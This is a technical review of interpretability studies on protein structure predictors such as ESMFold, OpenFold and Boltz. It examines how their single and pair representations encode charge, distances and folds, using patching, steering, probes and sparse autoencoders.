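The amino acid at each position implies its charge, and charge affects whether two strands attract each other. Natural hairpins often have a positive residue on one strand facing a negative one on the other. To find out whether ESMFold uses charge, Lu and colleagues computed a direction in the single representation,

v = (s̄_pos − s̄_neg) / |s̄_pos − s̄_neg|

where s̄_pos is the mean activation of lysine, arginine and histidine and s̄_neg that of aspartate and glutamate. The data came from 200 helical proteins, so that the direction would not pick up distance patterns typical of hairpins. In early blocks, projecting a residue's activation onto v separates positive from negative residues cleanly.

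They then pushed the two helices beside a loop towards opposite charges by adding 3 standard deviations along v to one helix and subtracting them from the other, in 15 consecutive blocks. They measured success as the share of residue pairs across the two segments that formed a backbone hydrogen bond, defined as a nitrogen and an oxygen less than 3.5 Å apart. Strong pushes can also bring these atoms together by making the whole protein collapse, so they excluded cases in which the radius of gyration, a measure of overall size, fell below 0.7 times its normal value. Hydrogen bonds formed mainly when the steering began in blocks 0 to 5, the same blocks in which patching the single representation works.

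As a control, the researchers gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge. The strands moved apart by up to about 10 Å, whether both charges were positive or both negative. In helical proteins, opposite charges drew the two helices together regardless of which one was positive. So the effect depends on whether the charges match, as it does in electrostatics. A property correlated with charge, such as side-chain length, would not obviously produce this pattern.

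Even with the control, the starting structure could explain part of the difference, because the equal charges were tried on hairpins and the opposite charges on helical proteins. The strands of a hairpin are already close together, so almost any disturbance will separate them. Two helices have more room to approach each other if a disturbance makes the protein more compact. Trying the equal charges on helical proteins and the opposite charges on hairpins would settle this.

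Distances between residues change even under a small push, which is evidence that charge has a real effect. *Two Stages of Folding* finds that, in proteins of at most 40 residues, distances start to change at a push of about 0.4 standard deviations, then change steadily, then level off. A push of 0.4 standard deviations is smaller than the ordinary variation between residues, so the effect does not depend on extreme activations. Results from stronger pushes are less reliable. Lu and colleagues note on the project's web page that proteins begin to collapse as opposite charges grow, possibly because the activations no longer resemble normal ones.

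All three networks respond in this way, OpenFold most strongly and Boltz-1 least. Boltz-1 responds least because its trunk cannot pass changes in the single representation to the pair representation. The remaining effect must reach the coordinates by another route, perhaps through the single representation, which its diffusion module also receives.

### Distances in the later blocks

Once patching the pair representation starts to work, that representation must contain something that determines the fold. Lu and colleagues trained their linear distance probes on 400 proteins and tested them on about 200. R² rises from a low score at block 0 to about 0.9 in late blocks. Liu and colleagues also find that distance can be read linearly from ESMFold's pair representation in deep blocks, but hardly at all from the single representation.

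The score at block 0 shows how well chain separation alone predicts distance in this set of proteins, but the set is not typical. Around half are helical, and within a helix the separation between two residues along the chain almost determines the distance between them in space.

Charge becomes somewhat harder to read from the pair representation in blocks 35 to 47 of all three networks. Lu and colleagues interpret this as the networks turning chemical information into geometry. The timing is consistent with this interpretation, but the probes can't show that the conversion happens.

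The attention bias β(z_ij), which the network already computes, offers a way to read out contacts without training a probe, by testing whether β is higher for residues in contact. It separates contacts from non-contacts with an AUROC close to 1 in ESMFold's late blocks and about 0.9 in OpenFold and Boltz-1. The contacts include close neighbours along the chain, which makes the task easier. However, in an example protein on the project page, β is nearly the same for all pairs in early blocks, even though chain separation is already available there. In late blocks, it also marks contacts between residues far apart along the chain.

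The bias also changes with the fold. After a successful pair patch at block 27, attention rises by up to 400% between residues in contact only in the donor and falls between residues in contact only in the target. Yet switching the bias off for ten blocks after such a patch reduces hairpin formation by only 10 to 20%. Most of the pair representation's effect must therefore reach the output in other ways. The most direct is through the structure module, which receives the pair vectors as input.

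Lu and colleagues tested this route by multiplying all pair vectors by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module. Larger factors gave larger proteins. Over the full range, the mean distance between Cα atoms changed by about 15 Å in ESMFold, 20 Å in OpenFold and 13 Å in Boltz-1. Scaling the single representation had almost no effect on this distance, even at a factor of 0, which removes the representation's content altogether. However, the mean distance is a crude measure and does not show whether the details of the structure were still right.

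They conclude that the pair representation works as a distance map whose magnitude sets the overall scale. But the response is not proportional. In a compact protein of 150 residues, Cα atoms are about 20 Å apart on average, so a proportional response would run from 0 to 40 Å, far more than the observed 15 Å. The protein may instead contract at small factors simply because ESMFold's structure module has less information about which residues should be apart, and so leaves them closer to the common origin where they all start. The expansion at factors above 1 is better evidence for their conclusion, because doubling the vectors neither adds nor removes information. In Boltz-1, however, most of the change happens at factors below 1.

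### Steering distances

The most direct test of the distance map is to move z_ij along the direction of the probe's weights. Lu and colleagues did this for residue pairs that would face each other in a hairpin, aiming for 5.5 Å, a typical distance between the Cα atoms of facing residues in antiparallel strands. They changed both z_ij and z_ji in ten consecutive blocks. Steering worked best within blocks 20 to 35, and at the peak about 40% of the pairs formed a hydrogen bond. In an ideal antiparallel hairpin, only every second facing pair has hydrogen bonds, so even complete success might give only about 50%.

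A push of 20 standard deviations is far too large for a target of 5.5 Å. For a least-squares probe, the standard deviation of the predicted distances is √R² times that of the true distances. If the true distances have a standard deviation of 10 Å and R² is 0.9, one standard deviation along the probe's direction corresponds to 9.5 Å, so a push of one standard deviation would bring a pair from 15 to 5.5 Å. A push of 20 would lower the prediction by 190 Å, to −175 Å, and the push is repeated in each of ten blocks.

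No ordinary protein produces such a pair vector. The trunk's normalisation layers would also shrink the enlarged vector back to a standard size, leaving it pointing almost entirely along the probe's direction and suppressing its other contents. The residues do move closer together, so later layers respond to the direction in roughly the expected way, but this does not prove that a normal-sized push would do the same. If only a huge push works, the other pairs may be overriding a single changed distance through the triangle layers, or the probe's direction may be only loosely related to what later layers use. Pushing the other way breaks the hydrogen bonds of an existing hairpin, but Lu and colleagues show this only as an animation and did not run the full experiment.

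The high R² in late blocks adds little support, since training already rewards distances that a linear readout can extract. The structures made by patching also have low pLDDT, the network's estimate of how accurate each part of its prediction is. Inverse folding, which proposes amino-acid sequences for a given backbone, failed to find sequences that fold into these structures. Low confidence is expected because the rest of the target still favours the original fold, but it means that the patches are evidence about how the network combines activations, not about which hairpins a real protein could form.

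These objections apply most strongly to the distance steering. They barely affect the evidence for the timing of the first stage, which comes from patches and from blocking one path, not from a probe that training has favoured. The training objective also doesn't explain why the network responds to small changes in charge, since it does not reward a readout of charge. The strongest evidence for the second stage is that late patches of the pair representation can change the fold, while late patches of the single representation cannot, and that the network's own attention bias picks out contacts. Both findings show that geometry in the pair representation affects the output. It is much less certain whether the middle blocks handle distance along the one direction the probe found.

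### Moving pair vectors between networks

The pair representations of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 resemble one another, although the networks were trained separately, take different inputs and need not use the same channels for the same purpose. *Two Stages of Folding* reports a CKA above 0.8 between ESMFold and OpenFold throughout the middle of the trunk, and typically 0.5 to 0.8 between Boltz-1 and either of the others.

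Whitened Procrustes alignment, which rotates one network's activations onto another's after equalising their spread, gives a similar ranking. Alignment is poor at block 0, improves quickly through blocks 5 to 15 and then levels off.

| Networks | R² after levelling off |
|---|---|
| ESMFold and OpenFold | about 0.9 |
| OpenFold and Boltz-1 | 0.8–0.9 |
| ESMFold and Boltz-1 | 0.7–0.8 |

A match this close can still miss details that affect the fold. Lu and colleagues therefore ran the donor protein through one network, translated the resulting pair vectors, and patched them into another network as it processed the target protein.

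Patches into ESMFold work best with its own vectors, which produce a hairpin in about 22% of cases at the peak. The peak is 15 to 17% with vectors from OpenFold and about 10% with vectors from Boltz-1. When ESMFold vectors are patched into OpenFold, the peak is 11%, and the paper has no firm explanation for this asymmetry. In all six combinations of donor and receiving network, the patches work only in blocks 25 to 40, the same late blocks as within a single network. Patching has no effect in the few early blocks that align slightly, which fits the idea that those blocks share only chain position.

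The exchange shows that a rotation and some stretching are enough to translate part of one network's geometry into a form that another can use. Other predictors might not arrive at this code, however. All three networks learned from the Protein Data Bank, have triangle layers and pass their pair vectors to a module that produces coordinates. Their shared training target may explain much of the agreement.

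### Combining several predictors

If pair vectors can be translated, they can also be averaged. Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) average them in *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* to improve predictions of molecular complexes. Their method, SoupFold, combines AlphaFold 3, ESMFold2, Protenix and OpenDDE. Protenix closely follows AlphaFold 3's training recipe, while OpenDDE's training emphasises difficult interactions, such as those between antibodies and their targets.

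One of the models acts as the anchor and produces the coordinates. For each of the others, a small network f_m with one hidden layer translates its pair vectors into the anchor's space. The diffusion module then receives the average

H = ( H_anchor + Σ_m f_m(H_m) ) / (1 + M)

where M is the number of other models, here three. Only the small networks need training. Jang and colleagues fitted them on 3,000 protein complexes by minimising the squared difference between translated and actual vectors, and left the predictors themselves unchanged. Because f_m is nonlinear, its success doesn't show that the models' spaces differ only by a rotation.

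The gains are largest for antibodies bound to their targets. The figures below show the percentage of 170 antibody–antigen interfaces in FoldBench that each method predicts acceptably, based on the most confident of 25 samples.

| Anchor | Alone | With the average |
|---|---|---|
| Protenix | 47.7 | 61.8 |
| ESMFold2 | 52.4 | 62.9 |
| OpenDDE | 59.4 | 68.2 |

Running all four models separately and picking the most confident of their 100 samples gives 60.6%, less than SoupFold with any of the three anchors. SoupFold's advantage over this simpler pooling method is much smaller or absent on other tasks. For ordinary protein–protein interfaces, pooling reaches 78.1% and SoupFold reaches 77.7% to 78.5%.

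Averaging can help even when models disagree, because a failed model contributes a weaker signal than a successful one. Jang and colleagues found that pair vectors at interfaces vary less across channels when the prediction is wrong. If a channel is at +2 in one model and −0.2 in another, for example, the average is +0.9, which keeps the sign of the stronger signal. In a linear distance code, averaging predictions of 6 Å and 20 Å would instead give 13 Å, which matches neither.

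They attribute the gains to each model having information that the others lack. In support, they report larger gains when the other models' vectors are strong and differ more from the anchor's. But averaging also removes errors, and does so best when the models' errors differ, so greater differences would predict larger gains even if no model had unique information.

The results on two complexes held together by molecular glues, small molecules that make two proteins stick together, are harder to explain by noise alone. All four models fail on both complexes, even in the best of 100 samples. Each model finds only some of the contacts between protein and small molecule, but together the four models find almost all of them, and SoupFold predicts both complexes correctly. Jang and colleagues selected these examples, and the method does not always help with molecular glues. With OpenDDE as the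 anchor, SoupFold lowers the success rate on 88 such complexes from 31.8% to 27.3%.

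## ESMFold and Boltz: what the single and pair representations each hold

Patching shows that ESMFold's pair representation affects the fold, but it doesn't show what else the pair vectors contain or what the single representation contributes once the fold has formed. To investigate this, Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on both representations. They conclude that the pair representation computes geometry, while the single representation mostly passes on information that ESM-2 had already computed about each residue. Research on Boltz-1 and Boltz-2 suggests a similar division, with a further split between distances within one molecule and distances between two molecules.

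### Sparse features at five depths of ESMFold

Liu and colleagues trained one SAE per representation at each of blocks 0, 12, 24, 36 and 47. They trained the single-representation SAEs on 95 million residues from 500,000 sequences, and the pair-representation SAEs on 4.8 million pairs sampled from 967 proteins. About one in seven dictionary entries became an active, labeled feature, leaving 5,595 features for the single representation and 2,972 for the pair representation.

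A language model sorted the features into categories. Liu and colleagues classed side-chain chemistry and position in the chain as sequence features, and contact and burial as geometric features. By this count, 91% of the pair features are geometric, compared with 57% of the single features.

These shares leave out secondary structure, functional sites and disulfide bonds (bonds between two cysteines), because each involves both sequence and spatial structure. The omitted categories make up 37% of the single features and 12% of the pair features, so leaving them out affects the size of the gap. But even if every omitted single feature counted as geometric and every omitted pair feature as sequence, the geometric share would still be higher for the pair features, at about 80% compared with 73%.

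The prompt's wording doesn't explain the pair result either. When the language model received the prompt used for the single representation, which asks about amino-acid identity, the geometric share of the pair features rose to 99%.

The share of features in the single representation that are geometric falls with depth, from 75% at block 0 to 43% at block 47. Clustering the feature labels gives 28 groups for the single representation, 13 of which are named after an amino acid. The pair representation has 18 groups, all of them relations such as contact, strand pairing and helix periodicity.

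Liu and colleagues checked the labels against real coordinates by training a probe on only the block 24 pair features whose labels mention strands. It scored an AUROC of 0.938 for strand pairing and 0.839 for the helix contact between residues i and i + 4. A probe trained on the features with helix labels scored 0.737 for strand pairing and 0.989 for the helix contact. Random groups of the same size scored about 0.67 on both. The helix result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a feature that only records a chain separation of four could also score well, depending on which pairs served as non-contacts.

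### What the trunk adds to ESM-2

ESMFold's trunk takes ESM-2's activations as input, so ESM-2 may have already computed a property found in the trunk. Liu and colleagues therefore compared a probe on ESM-2's last layer with a probe on the same activations plus the trunk's sparse features. As a control, they shuffled the trunk features across examples, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.010.

| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features | Gain |
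|---|---|---|---|
| Residue contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | 0.318 |
| Ladder continuation (whether strand pairing carries on) | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.209 |
| Strand orientation | 0.873 | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| Metal binding | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.014 |
| Strand | 0.961 | 0.969 | 0.008 |
| Active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.006 |
| Ligand binding | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.001 |
| Burial | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

The trunk features help with relations between two residues but barely help with properties of a single residue. Scores for most single-residue properties were already close to the maximum, but the score for burial, which measures how far inside the protein a residue lies, had plenty of room to improve.

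The lack of gain for burial is odd because burial is a geometric property. Elsewhere in the same paper, burial becomes easier to detect deeper in the trunk, and it can be detected from trunk features with an AUROC of 0.95 even among residues of the same amino acid. These scores come from different tests and are not directly comparable, but the lack of gain may reflect how this probe used the features rather than a lack of burial information in the trunk.

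The pair features predict whether two strands are parallel or antiparallel with an AUROC of 0.965, the best evidence that a pair vector holds more than a distance. Distance alone gives an AUROC of 0.511, barely better than chance, because facing residues are almost equally far apart in both orientations (the averages differ by 0.05 Å).

The relative orientation of two strands determines which neighbouring residues face each other. If residues 10 and 40 face each other, then 12 faces 42 in parallel strands and 38 in antiparallel strands. The probe receives only the features for residues 10 and 40, so their pair vector must contain information about neighbouring pairs, the directions of the two strands, or something correlated with these.

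Chain separation is one such correlate. The two antiparallel strands of a hairpin can be a few residues apart along the chain. Neighbouring parallel strands need a longer connection, because the chain has to return to the end where the first strand began. Liu and colleagues compared pairs at similar distances in space, but chain separation could still differ between those pairs, and the pair representation contains it from the start. The same kind of probe also reaches 0.862 on ESM-2's vectors, so much of the orientation is readable before the trunk.

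### Whether ESM-2 lacked the contacts

The gain for contacts, from 0.636 to 0.954, seems to suggest that ESM-2 contains little information about which residues touch. But regressions on its attention maps find contacts with high precision. Liu and colleagues' probe ignores those maps and uses only the vectors of the two residues, which it scores as

a·s_i + b·s_j + Σ_k c_k s_ik s_jk

where s_ik is channel k of residue i's vector, and a, b and c are learned weights. Each product in the sum pairs a channel with the same channel of the other residue. An attention head applies learned matrices to the vectors first, so its score can pair any channel with any other:

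Σ_kl M_kl s_ik s_jl

For example, suppose that four sequence motifs, A, B, C and D, each have their own channel, and that A touches B and C touches D. Every same-channel product is then zero for the pairs A–B, C–D, A–D and C–B. Only the separate terms for the two residues remain, and these cannot score both A–B and C–D above both A–D and C–B. An attention head can do this with one large weight for A with B and another for C with D. If ESM-2 stores contacts as pairs of motifs, as Zhang and colleagues argue, Liu and colleagues' probe could miss much of what the vectors contain.

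ESMFold's pair representation starts with only the separation between residues along the chain. Anything it later contains about a particular protein's contacts must come from ESM-2's vectors, interpreted by weights that the trunk learned from known structures. The information was therefore already in those vectors, and the gain of 0.318 measures how much more readable the trunk makes it.

The trunk may partly repeat computation that ESM-2 has already done, since ESM-2's attention heads pick out many contacts before the trunk runs. Fitting a regression to ESM-2's attention maps and scoring it on the same residue pairs would show what the trunk adds.

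### Distances in the pair vectors

A linear probe that predicts distance from ESMFold's raw pair vectors reaches an R² of 0.62 at block 24 and 0.67 at block 47. The sparse features score 0.02 higher at both blocks. The pairwise probe on ESM-2's last layer scores −0.11, so on new proteins it does worse than guessing the mean. With 7,680 inputs for each pair, this probe can easily fit patterns that hold only for its training proteins, so its score understates what ESM-2's vectors contain.

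Lu and colleagues found an R² of about 0.9 in ESMFold's late blocks, and Khire, Manikandan and colleagues (2026), in *Match and Correct*, report 0.93 for the last block of OpenFold. Much of the difference from 0.67 probably comes from differences between the tests. Khire and colleagues predicted the distances in OpenFold's own final structure, kept only proteins that OpenFold predicts well, and gave the probe both z_ij and z_ji. Their probe already scores 0.50 at the first layer, whereas chain separation alone gives 0.03 on Liu and colleagues' pairs, which suggests that the OpenFold pairs are easier.

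Khire and colleagues also followed the distances through all 48 layers on 552 proteins, with recycling switched off. R² rose to 0.83 by layer 18, barely changed until layer 33, and then rose again. They converted the predicted distances into coordinates and compared the results with OpenFold's final structures using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 usually means two structures have the same fold. The average score passed 0.5 by layer 9 and 0.7 by layer 18.

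A probe predicts each distance separately, so its predictions need not fit together. For every three residues, Khire and colleagues measured by how much the longest predicted side exceeded the sum of the other two:

δ = max(c − a − b, 0)

These violations peak at layers 6 to 10, fall to a low at layers 20 to 22, peak again at layers 30 to 34 and then decline, so AlphaFold2's design does not steadily improve the consistency of the distances from layer to layer.

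The frequency of violations could depend only on the size of the probe's errors. To check, Khire and colleagues shuffled the errors among pairs at similar distances. The shuffled predictions violated the triangle inequality much more often than the real ones at every layer, so the errors are coordinated across triangles. But violations in the shuffled predictions rise and fall similarly, so the two declines may only reflect changes in the size of the errors. They do not identify which parts of the network cause the declines.

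### Tracing features from block to block

Liu and colleagues next asked which features in one block drive which features in a later block. They used integrated gradients, a method that scales the upstream features from zero to their actual values and adds up how the downstream feature responds along the way:

E_ab = f_a ∫₀¹ ∂g_b(αf)/∂f_a dα

Here f_a is the activation of upstream feature a, and g_b is downstream feature b as a function of all upstream features f. If g_b is the product of two upstream features with activations 3 and 2, each receives a credit of 3, and the credits add up to the output of 6.

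Of the total credit, 65.2% runs from pair features to pair features, 31.8% from single to pair, 2.8% from single to single, and about 0.2% from pair to single. These totals mix two dictionaries whose activations have different scales, so only comparisons between sources of the same target are reliable. Those comparisons also show that the pair representation depends far more on the single representation than the reverse, since single features supply about a third of the credit to pair features, while pair features supply less than a tenth of the credit to single features.

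To test the links, Liu and colleagues removed an upstream feature during a normal run and measured how much its downstream partner changed. In the single representation, the partner changed 1.42 times as much as it did after a control change of the same size and with the same component along the partner's direction. Removing the feature had the larger effect in 62% of 1,063 cases, compared with about 50% expected if the two changes were equally effective. In the pair representation, the ratio was 1.64, and removal had the larger effect in 88% of cases. The links are therefore real on average in both representations, but they are weak in the single representation, where many did no better than the control. Removing any single feature also left the predicted fold largely the same.

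They also checked whether the links make biochemical sense. One strong link runs from a leucine feature to a feature for long-range pairs about 12 Å apart, which is plausible because leucine tends to lie in the protein's core, where distant parts of the chain meet. Automatic rules based on keywords in the labels supported 79% of links within either representation, 75% of those from single to pair, and 63% of those from pair to single.

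These percentages mean little because the rules are too loose. A single-representation feature in the contact category counts as matching any of the four classes of pair geometry, and pair features that fit none of the four are left out, so every link between a contact feature and a pair feature passes. A fairer test would apply the same rules to randomly matched features and report how many pass.

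Some of the rejections are also artefacts. The rules list no relation between local structure and distant contacts, so they reject any link from a loop feature to a long-range contact. Liu and colleagues attribute these rejections to gaps in the rules. Two other rejected links are harder to justify. A helix-contact feature drives a valine feature, although valine disfavours helices, and a feature for glycine and histidine drives one for disulfide bonds, which only cysteines can form.

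### Secondary structure in Boltz-1's single representation

In ESMFold, the single representation can update the pair representation in every block but receives little from it. In Boltz-1's trunk, information can flow only from the pair representation to the single representation. Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, tested what the single representation can do under this constraint.

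Linear probes on it recognise helix, strand and coil (everything else) with F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.90 throughout the trunk. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged residues that are correct, and recall R, the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The version here is lenient, because it counts a whole helix as found if the probe flags one of its residues.

Jedryszek and colleagues then added each probe's direction to the single representation of 97 proteins held out from probe training. Adding the helix direction at the end of the trunk raised the share of helical residues by 3.9 percentage points more than adding a random vector of equal length did, and the coil direction raised the share of coil residues by 6.1 points. The added vector was about 15 to 19% as long as a typical residue vector, and the network's confidence in its predictions hardly changed.

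The strand direction identified strands with an F1 of 0.78 but did not produce them in the same proteins. Instead, it turned some helix into coil. It did not raise the share of strands by more than 0.3 points at any of 13 layers at the same dose.

Their explanation is that a strand has to pair with another strand, and a vector for one residue does not specify which one. A helix forms hydrogen bonds between residues four places apart, so a signal at each residue may be enough to produce one. Boltz-1's pair representation can specify a strand's partner, but changes to the single representation never reach the pair representation. Lu and colleagues successfully steered distances by changing Boltz-1's pair vectors, which fits this explanation. A direct test would add a strand signal to the pair vectors of the same 97 proteins.

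Removing the helix or coil direction changed the amount of helix or coil by at most 0.4 points. The network may still need the information, because removing one direction leaves some of it behind. Even after a more thorough removal, which made the averages for helix, strand and coil equal, a nonlinear probe could still detect helices with an AUROC of 0.652, down from 0.940.

Linear probes can still read geometry from the diffusion module, which produces Boltz-1's coordinates, but they recover less of the chemistry. Between the last trunk layer and the deepest diffusion layer examined, the F1 scores for helix, strand and coil changed by at most 0.02. F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.66 for amino-acid identity, and from 0.76 to 0.35 for signal peptides, short segments that direct a protein's transport. The module may still use chemical information from the trunk without storing it in a form that a linear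 probe can detect.

Some newer designs give the single representation an even smaller role. *BioEmu2* (2026) describes a network that emulates the motions of biological molecules and has 48 trunk layers that update only the pair representation. *Two Stages of Folding* reports that switching off the path from pair to single in ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 has little effect at any depth. Together, the two papers suggest that a trunk can develop geometry without repeatedly passing it through the vectors of individual residues.

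### PairSAE: shared features for both representations

Separate SAEs for the single and pair representations cannot show whether a concept extends over both. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained one set of features to reconstruct both representations in Boltz-2. Boltz-2 uses one token for each standard residue and one for each atom of a small molecule. PairSAE gives each token a sparse feature vector h_i, so the number of feature vectors grows with the number of tokens rather than with its square.

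PairSAE summarises all the pairs that include a given token in a short vector. For N tokens, it arranges the pair representation as a matrix with N rows, where row i contains the N × 128 numbers in z_i1 to z_iN. A singular value decomposition finds the directions that best reproduce the rows and gives each token a coordinate along each direction. PairSAE keeps the first 64 coordinates for each token. It repeats the procedure for z_1i to z_Ni, which gives another 64, and joins all 128 to the 384 numbers of the token's single vector. The encoder turns these 512 numbers into a sparse combination of 16,384 features.

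The summary uses a separate decomposition for each complex, and the sign of every direction is arbitrary. The tenth coordinate can therefore describe one pattern in one complex and the opposite pattern, or an unrelated one, in another. Consistent features are difficult to learn from these coordinates because the encoder applies the same weights to every complex.

Migliorini and colleagues tested the features on annotations from UniProt, a protein database. For each annotation they picked the best single feature and a threshold, then counted how many annotations reached an F1 of at least 0.5.

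| Features | Recall counted per token | Recall counted per complex |
|---|---|---|
| PairSAE, middle layer | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, layer 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Individual neurons of ESM-2 (650 million parameters) | 0.8% | 19.7% |

The baseline is weak because it has only 1,280 raw channels, taken from the last layer of ESM-2, while the SAE has learned to separate 16,384 features. Even within ESM-2, SAE features match far more annotations than raw neurons do. An SAE trained only on Boltz-2's single representation would show whether the pair information helps.

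The absolute scores may be too low, however, because UniProt leaves many residues without annotations. Jedryszek and colleagues' helix probe had an F1 of 0.41 when scored against the curated part of UniProt, but 0.85 against DSSP, which assigns a state to every residue. Of the residues that the probe predicted as helices and UniProt counted as errors, 90% were helices according to DSSP.

The features also predict part of Boltz-2's estimate of how strongly a small molecule binds. A regression on 291 features from layer 64 reached an R² of 0.53 on a test set and 0.82 on its training data. Migliorini and colleagues ran Boltz-2 without alignments to save computation. Its binding estimates differ substantially with alignments, so these features may not explain its normal predictions.

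For geometry, the main limitation is in the decoder. PairSAE reconstructs each pair vector as

ẑ_ij = D_row h_i + D_col h_j + b

which is a term for the row token plus a term for the column token, with a constant vector b. This cannot express that two particular residues belong together. In the hairpin whose strands run from residue 10 to 14 and from 17 to 21, residue 10 faces 21 and residue 14 faces 17. The other two combinations are too far apart to touch. With 1 for contact and 0 for no contact, the table is:

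| | Residue 17 | Residue 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Residue 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Residue 14 | 1 | 0 |

If every entry is a row term r plus a column term c, the two contact entries add up to

(r_10 + c_21) + (r_14 + c_17)

and the two non-contact entries add up to

(r_10 + c_17) + (r_14 + c_21)

These sums are equal for any values of r and c, but in the table they are 2 and 0. The closest fit is 0.5 in all four places, which is just the average. Applying a threshold doesn't help, because if the two entries that should be 1 were above it and the other two were below it, the sums could not be equal. The same argument applies to every channel of ẑ_ij and to every weighted sum of channels, so a larger dictionary would not solve the problem.

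The decoder can still express that a residue near the centre of a protein is close to most others, but to represent specific contacts it would need products of features from both tokens, like those in ESMFold's single-to-pair step. Migliorini and colleagues report no score for how well PairSAE reconstructs the pair representation. Its annotation scores concern tokens and complexes, so they do not measure whether it captured relations between particular residues. Liu and colleagues' pair SAEs avoid the decoder's limitation by decoding each pair vector from its own features, but they require a separate set of activations for every pair.

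### Distances within and between molecules

A co-folding model has to determine both the shape of each molecule and how the molecules fit together, and its pair representation contains separate entries for the two tasks. A complex of a 200-residue protein and a 100-residue protein has 90,000 ordered residue pairs, including each residue paired with itself. Of these, 50,000 are within a single chain and 40,000 are between the two chains.

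*How Do Co-folding Models Organize Structural Information?* (ICML 2026) divides Boltz-1's pair representation into within-chain and between-chain parts and studies them with ablation, probes and patching. The within-chain part encodes the geometry of each chain, and the between-chain part controls how the molecules are arranged relative to one another. The single representation contains atomic detail inside each token. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' division for ESMFold, except that residue-level detail in Boltz-1 includes some geometry, as the helix and coil experiments also show.

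Linear probes show that within-chain distances come largely from processing the multiple sequence alignment, before the main trunk. Between-chain distances develop gradually across the trunk's layers in every recycling pass.

A likely reason is that the trunk has less evidence from co-variation when it places molecules relative to one another. An alignment of one protein contains evidence about contacts within that protein. Evidence about contacts between two proteins requires matching each sequence of one protein to a sequence of the other from the same organism, and a small molecule has no alignment.

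*Two Stages of Folding* finds that patching in copied pair vectors can change the fold across nearly all of Boltz-1's trunk, a wider range than in ESMFold or OpenFold, although the effect peaks in late blocks in all three. This wider range also fits the early origin of within-chain distances, since the copied hairpins lie within a single chain. In Boltz-1, processing the alignment can supply much of their geometry before the first trunk block, whereas ESMFold has to build it up inside the trunk.

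Many proteins change shape when a small molecule binds, which affects both the within-chain and between-chain parts of the pair representation. The ICML study patched activations between ligand-free (apo) and ligand-bound (holo) runs to find where Boltz-1 computes this change. The trunk's output to the diffusion module did not fully resolve the new backbone shape. The two parts were partly inconsistent, and the diffusion module had to reconcile them. For example, the within-chain part might describe a pocket 8 Å wide while the between-chain part places a molecule in it that needs 10 Å.

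If the reconciliation is incomplete, the predicted protein should move less than the real one. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) reports such a case for Boltz-2 and a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. In crystal structures, two helices shift by 1.5 to 2.5 Å when a certain ligand binds. Boltz-2 puts the ligand in the right pocket but moves the helices by only about 0.2 Å. The result covers a single protein, and Boltz-2 is the successor of the network that the ICML study examined. The evidence also comes from output structures, so it does not show whether the same inconsistency inside the trunk causes the small shift.

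## AlphaFold2 and Boltz-2 under perturbation: what they know beyond one structure

The patching and steering experiments show how a network arrives at the structure it predicts. Other researchers withhold part of the input, weaken the weights or search for unlikely outputs to test whether the network has also learned which other shapes a chain could take and how plausible each one is. Most of these tests measure only the predicted structures, so they give indirect evidence about the network's internal representations.

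### A learned energy function

Many proteins reach their shape in the cell with no alignment to guide them, because their atoms settle into an arrangement of low energy. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, propose that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function of its own. By energy they mean any function that has its optimum near the real structure and roughly tracks how likely a chain is to adopt each shape, not a physical free energy. In idealised form, the later layers would then repeat the step

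x_(t+1) = x_t − η ∇E(x_t; a)

where x_t is the structure after step t, a is the amino-acid sequence, E is the learned energy and η is the step size. Such steps lead only to the bottom of the valley in which they start. The alignment's role would be to choose the right valley, which would explain why accuracy collapses without one even if E is good.

If this is right, AlphaFold2 should recognise a good structure without any co-variation. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate structures of varying quality. They supplied one candidate at a time as a template and gave no alignment. They also hid the template's amino acids and side chains beyond Cβ, because a matching template sequence made the network overconfident. Their score was

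pLDDT × pTM × TM(candidate, output)

The first two factors are the network's estimates of its local and overall accuracy. The third is the TM-score between the candidate and the output, which lowers the composite score when the output differs from the candidate.

The score's rank correlation with the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.831 for DeepAccNet, a network built for this task, and 0.760 for Rosetta's hand-designed energy function. Without a template or alignment, AlphaFold2's own predictions for these proteins had an average TM-score of only 0.408, so it could identify good structures that it could not produce from the sequence alone. AlphaFold2 also beat every method entered for the same task at CASP14. The proteins there were new, so memorised structures are unlikely to explain the ranking.

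The score depends on how well a candidate structure fits its sequence, not just on whether it looks like a typical protein. Roney and Ovchinnikov showed this by running the test in reverse. They held a backbone fixed and adjusted the sequence until the network's predicted distances matched that backbone. On average, 29.1% of the resulting residues were the natural ones, compared with about 5% for random choices among twenty amino acids.

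This fit must be readable from the network's final representations, because the confidence estimates are computed from them. But those readouts are trained to predict accuracy, so a good ranking doesn't show that the network has an energy function that its layers lower step by step. Tracking the confidence of partly folded structures from block to block would test that more directly.

### How far the downhill steps reach

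A network that moves downhill should repair a slightly damaged structure but not a badly damaged one. In *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information*, Gut and Lemmin (2024) damaged the true structures of CASP14 proteins and gave AlphaFold2 the damaged versions as templates, along with each protein's own sequence but no sequences from related proteins.

Random shifts of about 1 Å in every coordinate barely affected the overall fold, and AlphaFold2 repaired much of the local damage, raising the lDDT from 0.66 to 0.82. When Gut and Lemmin flattened the structures onto a plane, the TM-score fell to 0.49, and AlphaFold2 raised it to 0.86. When they flattened the structures onto a line, AlphaFold2's output reached a TM-score of only 0.44.

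A flat template has no handedness, so it could not indicate which of the two mirror-image folds was correct. The average of 0.86 for recovery from flat templates means that the network usually chose the right one, and it must have learned this preference in training.

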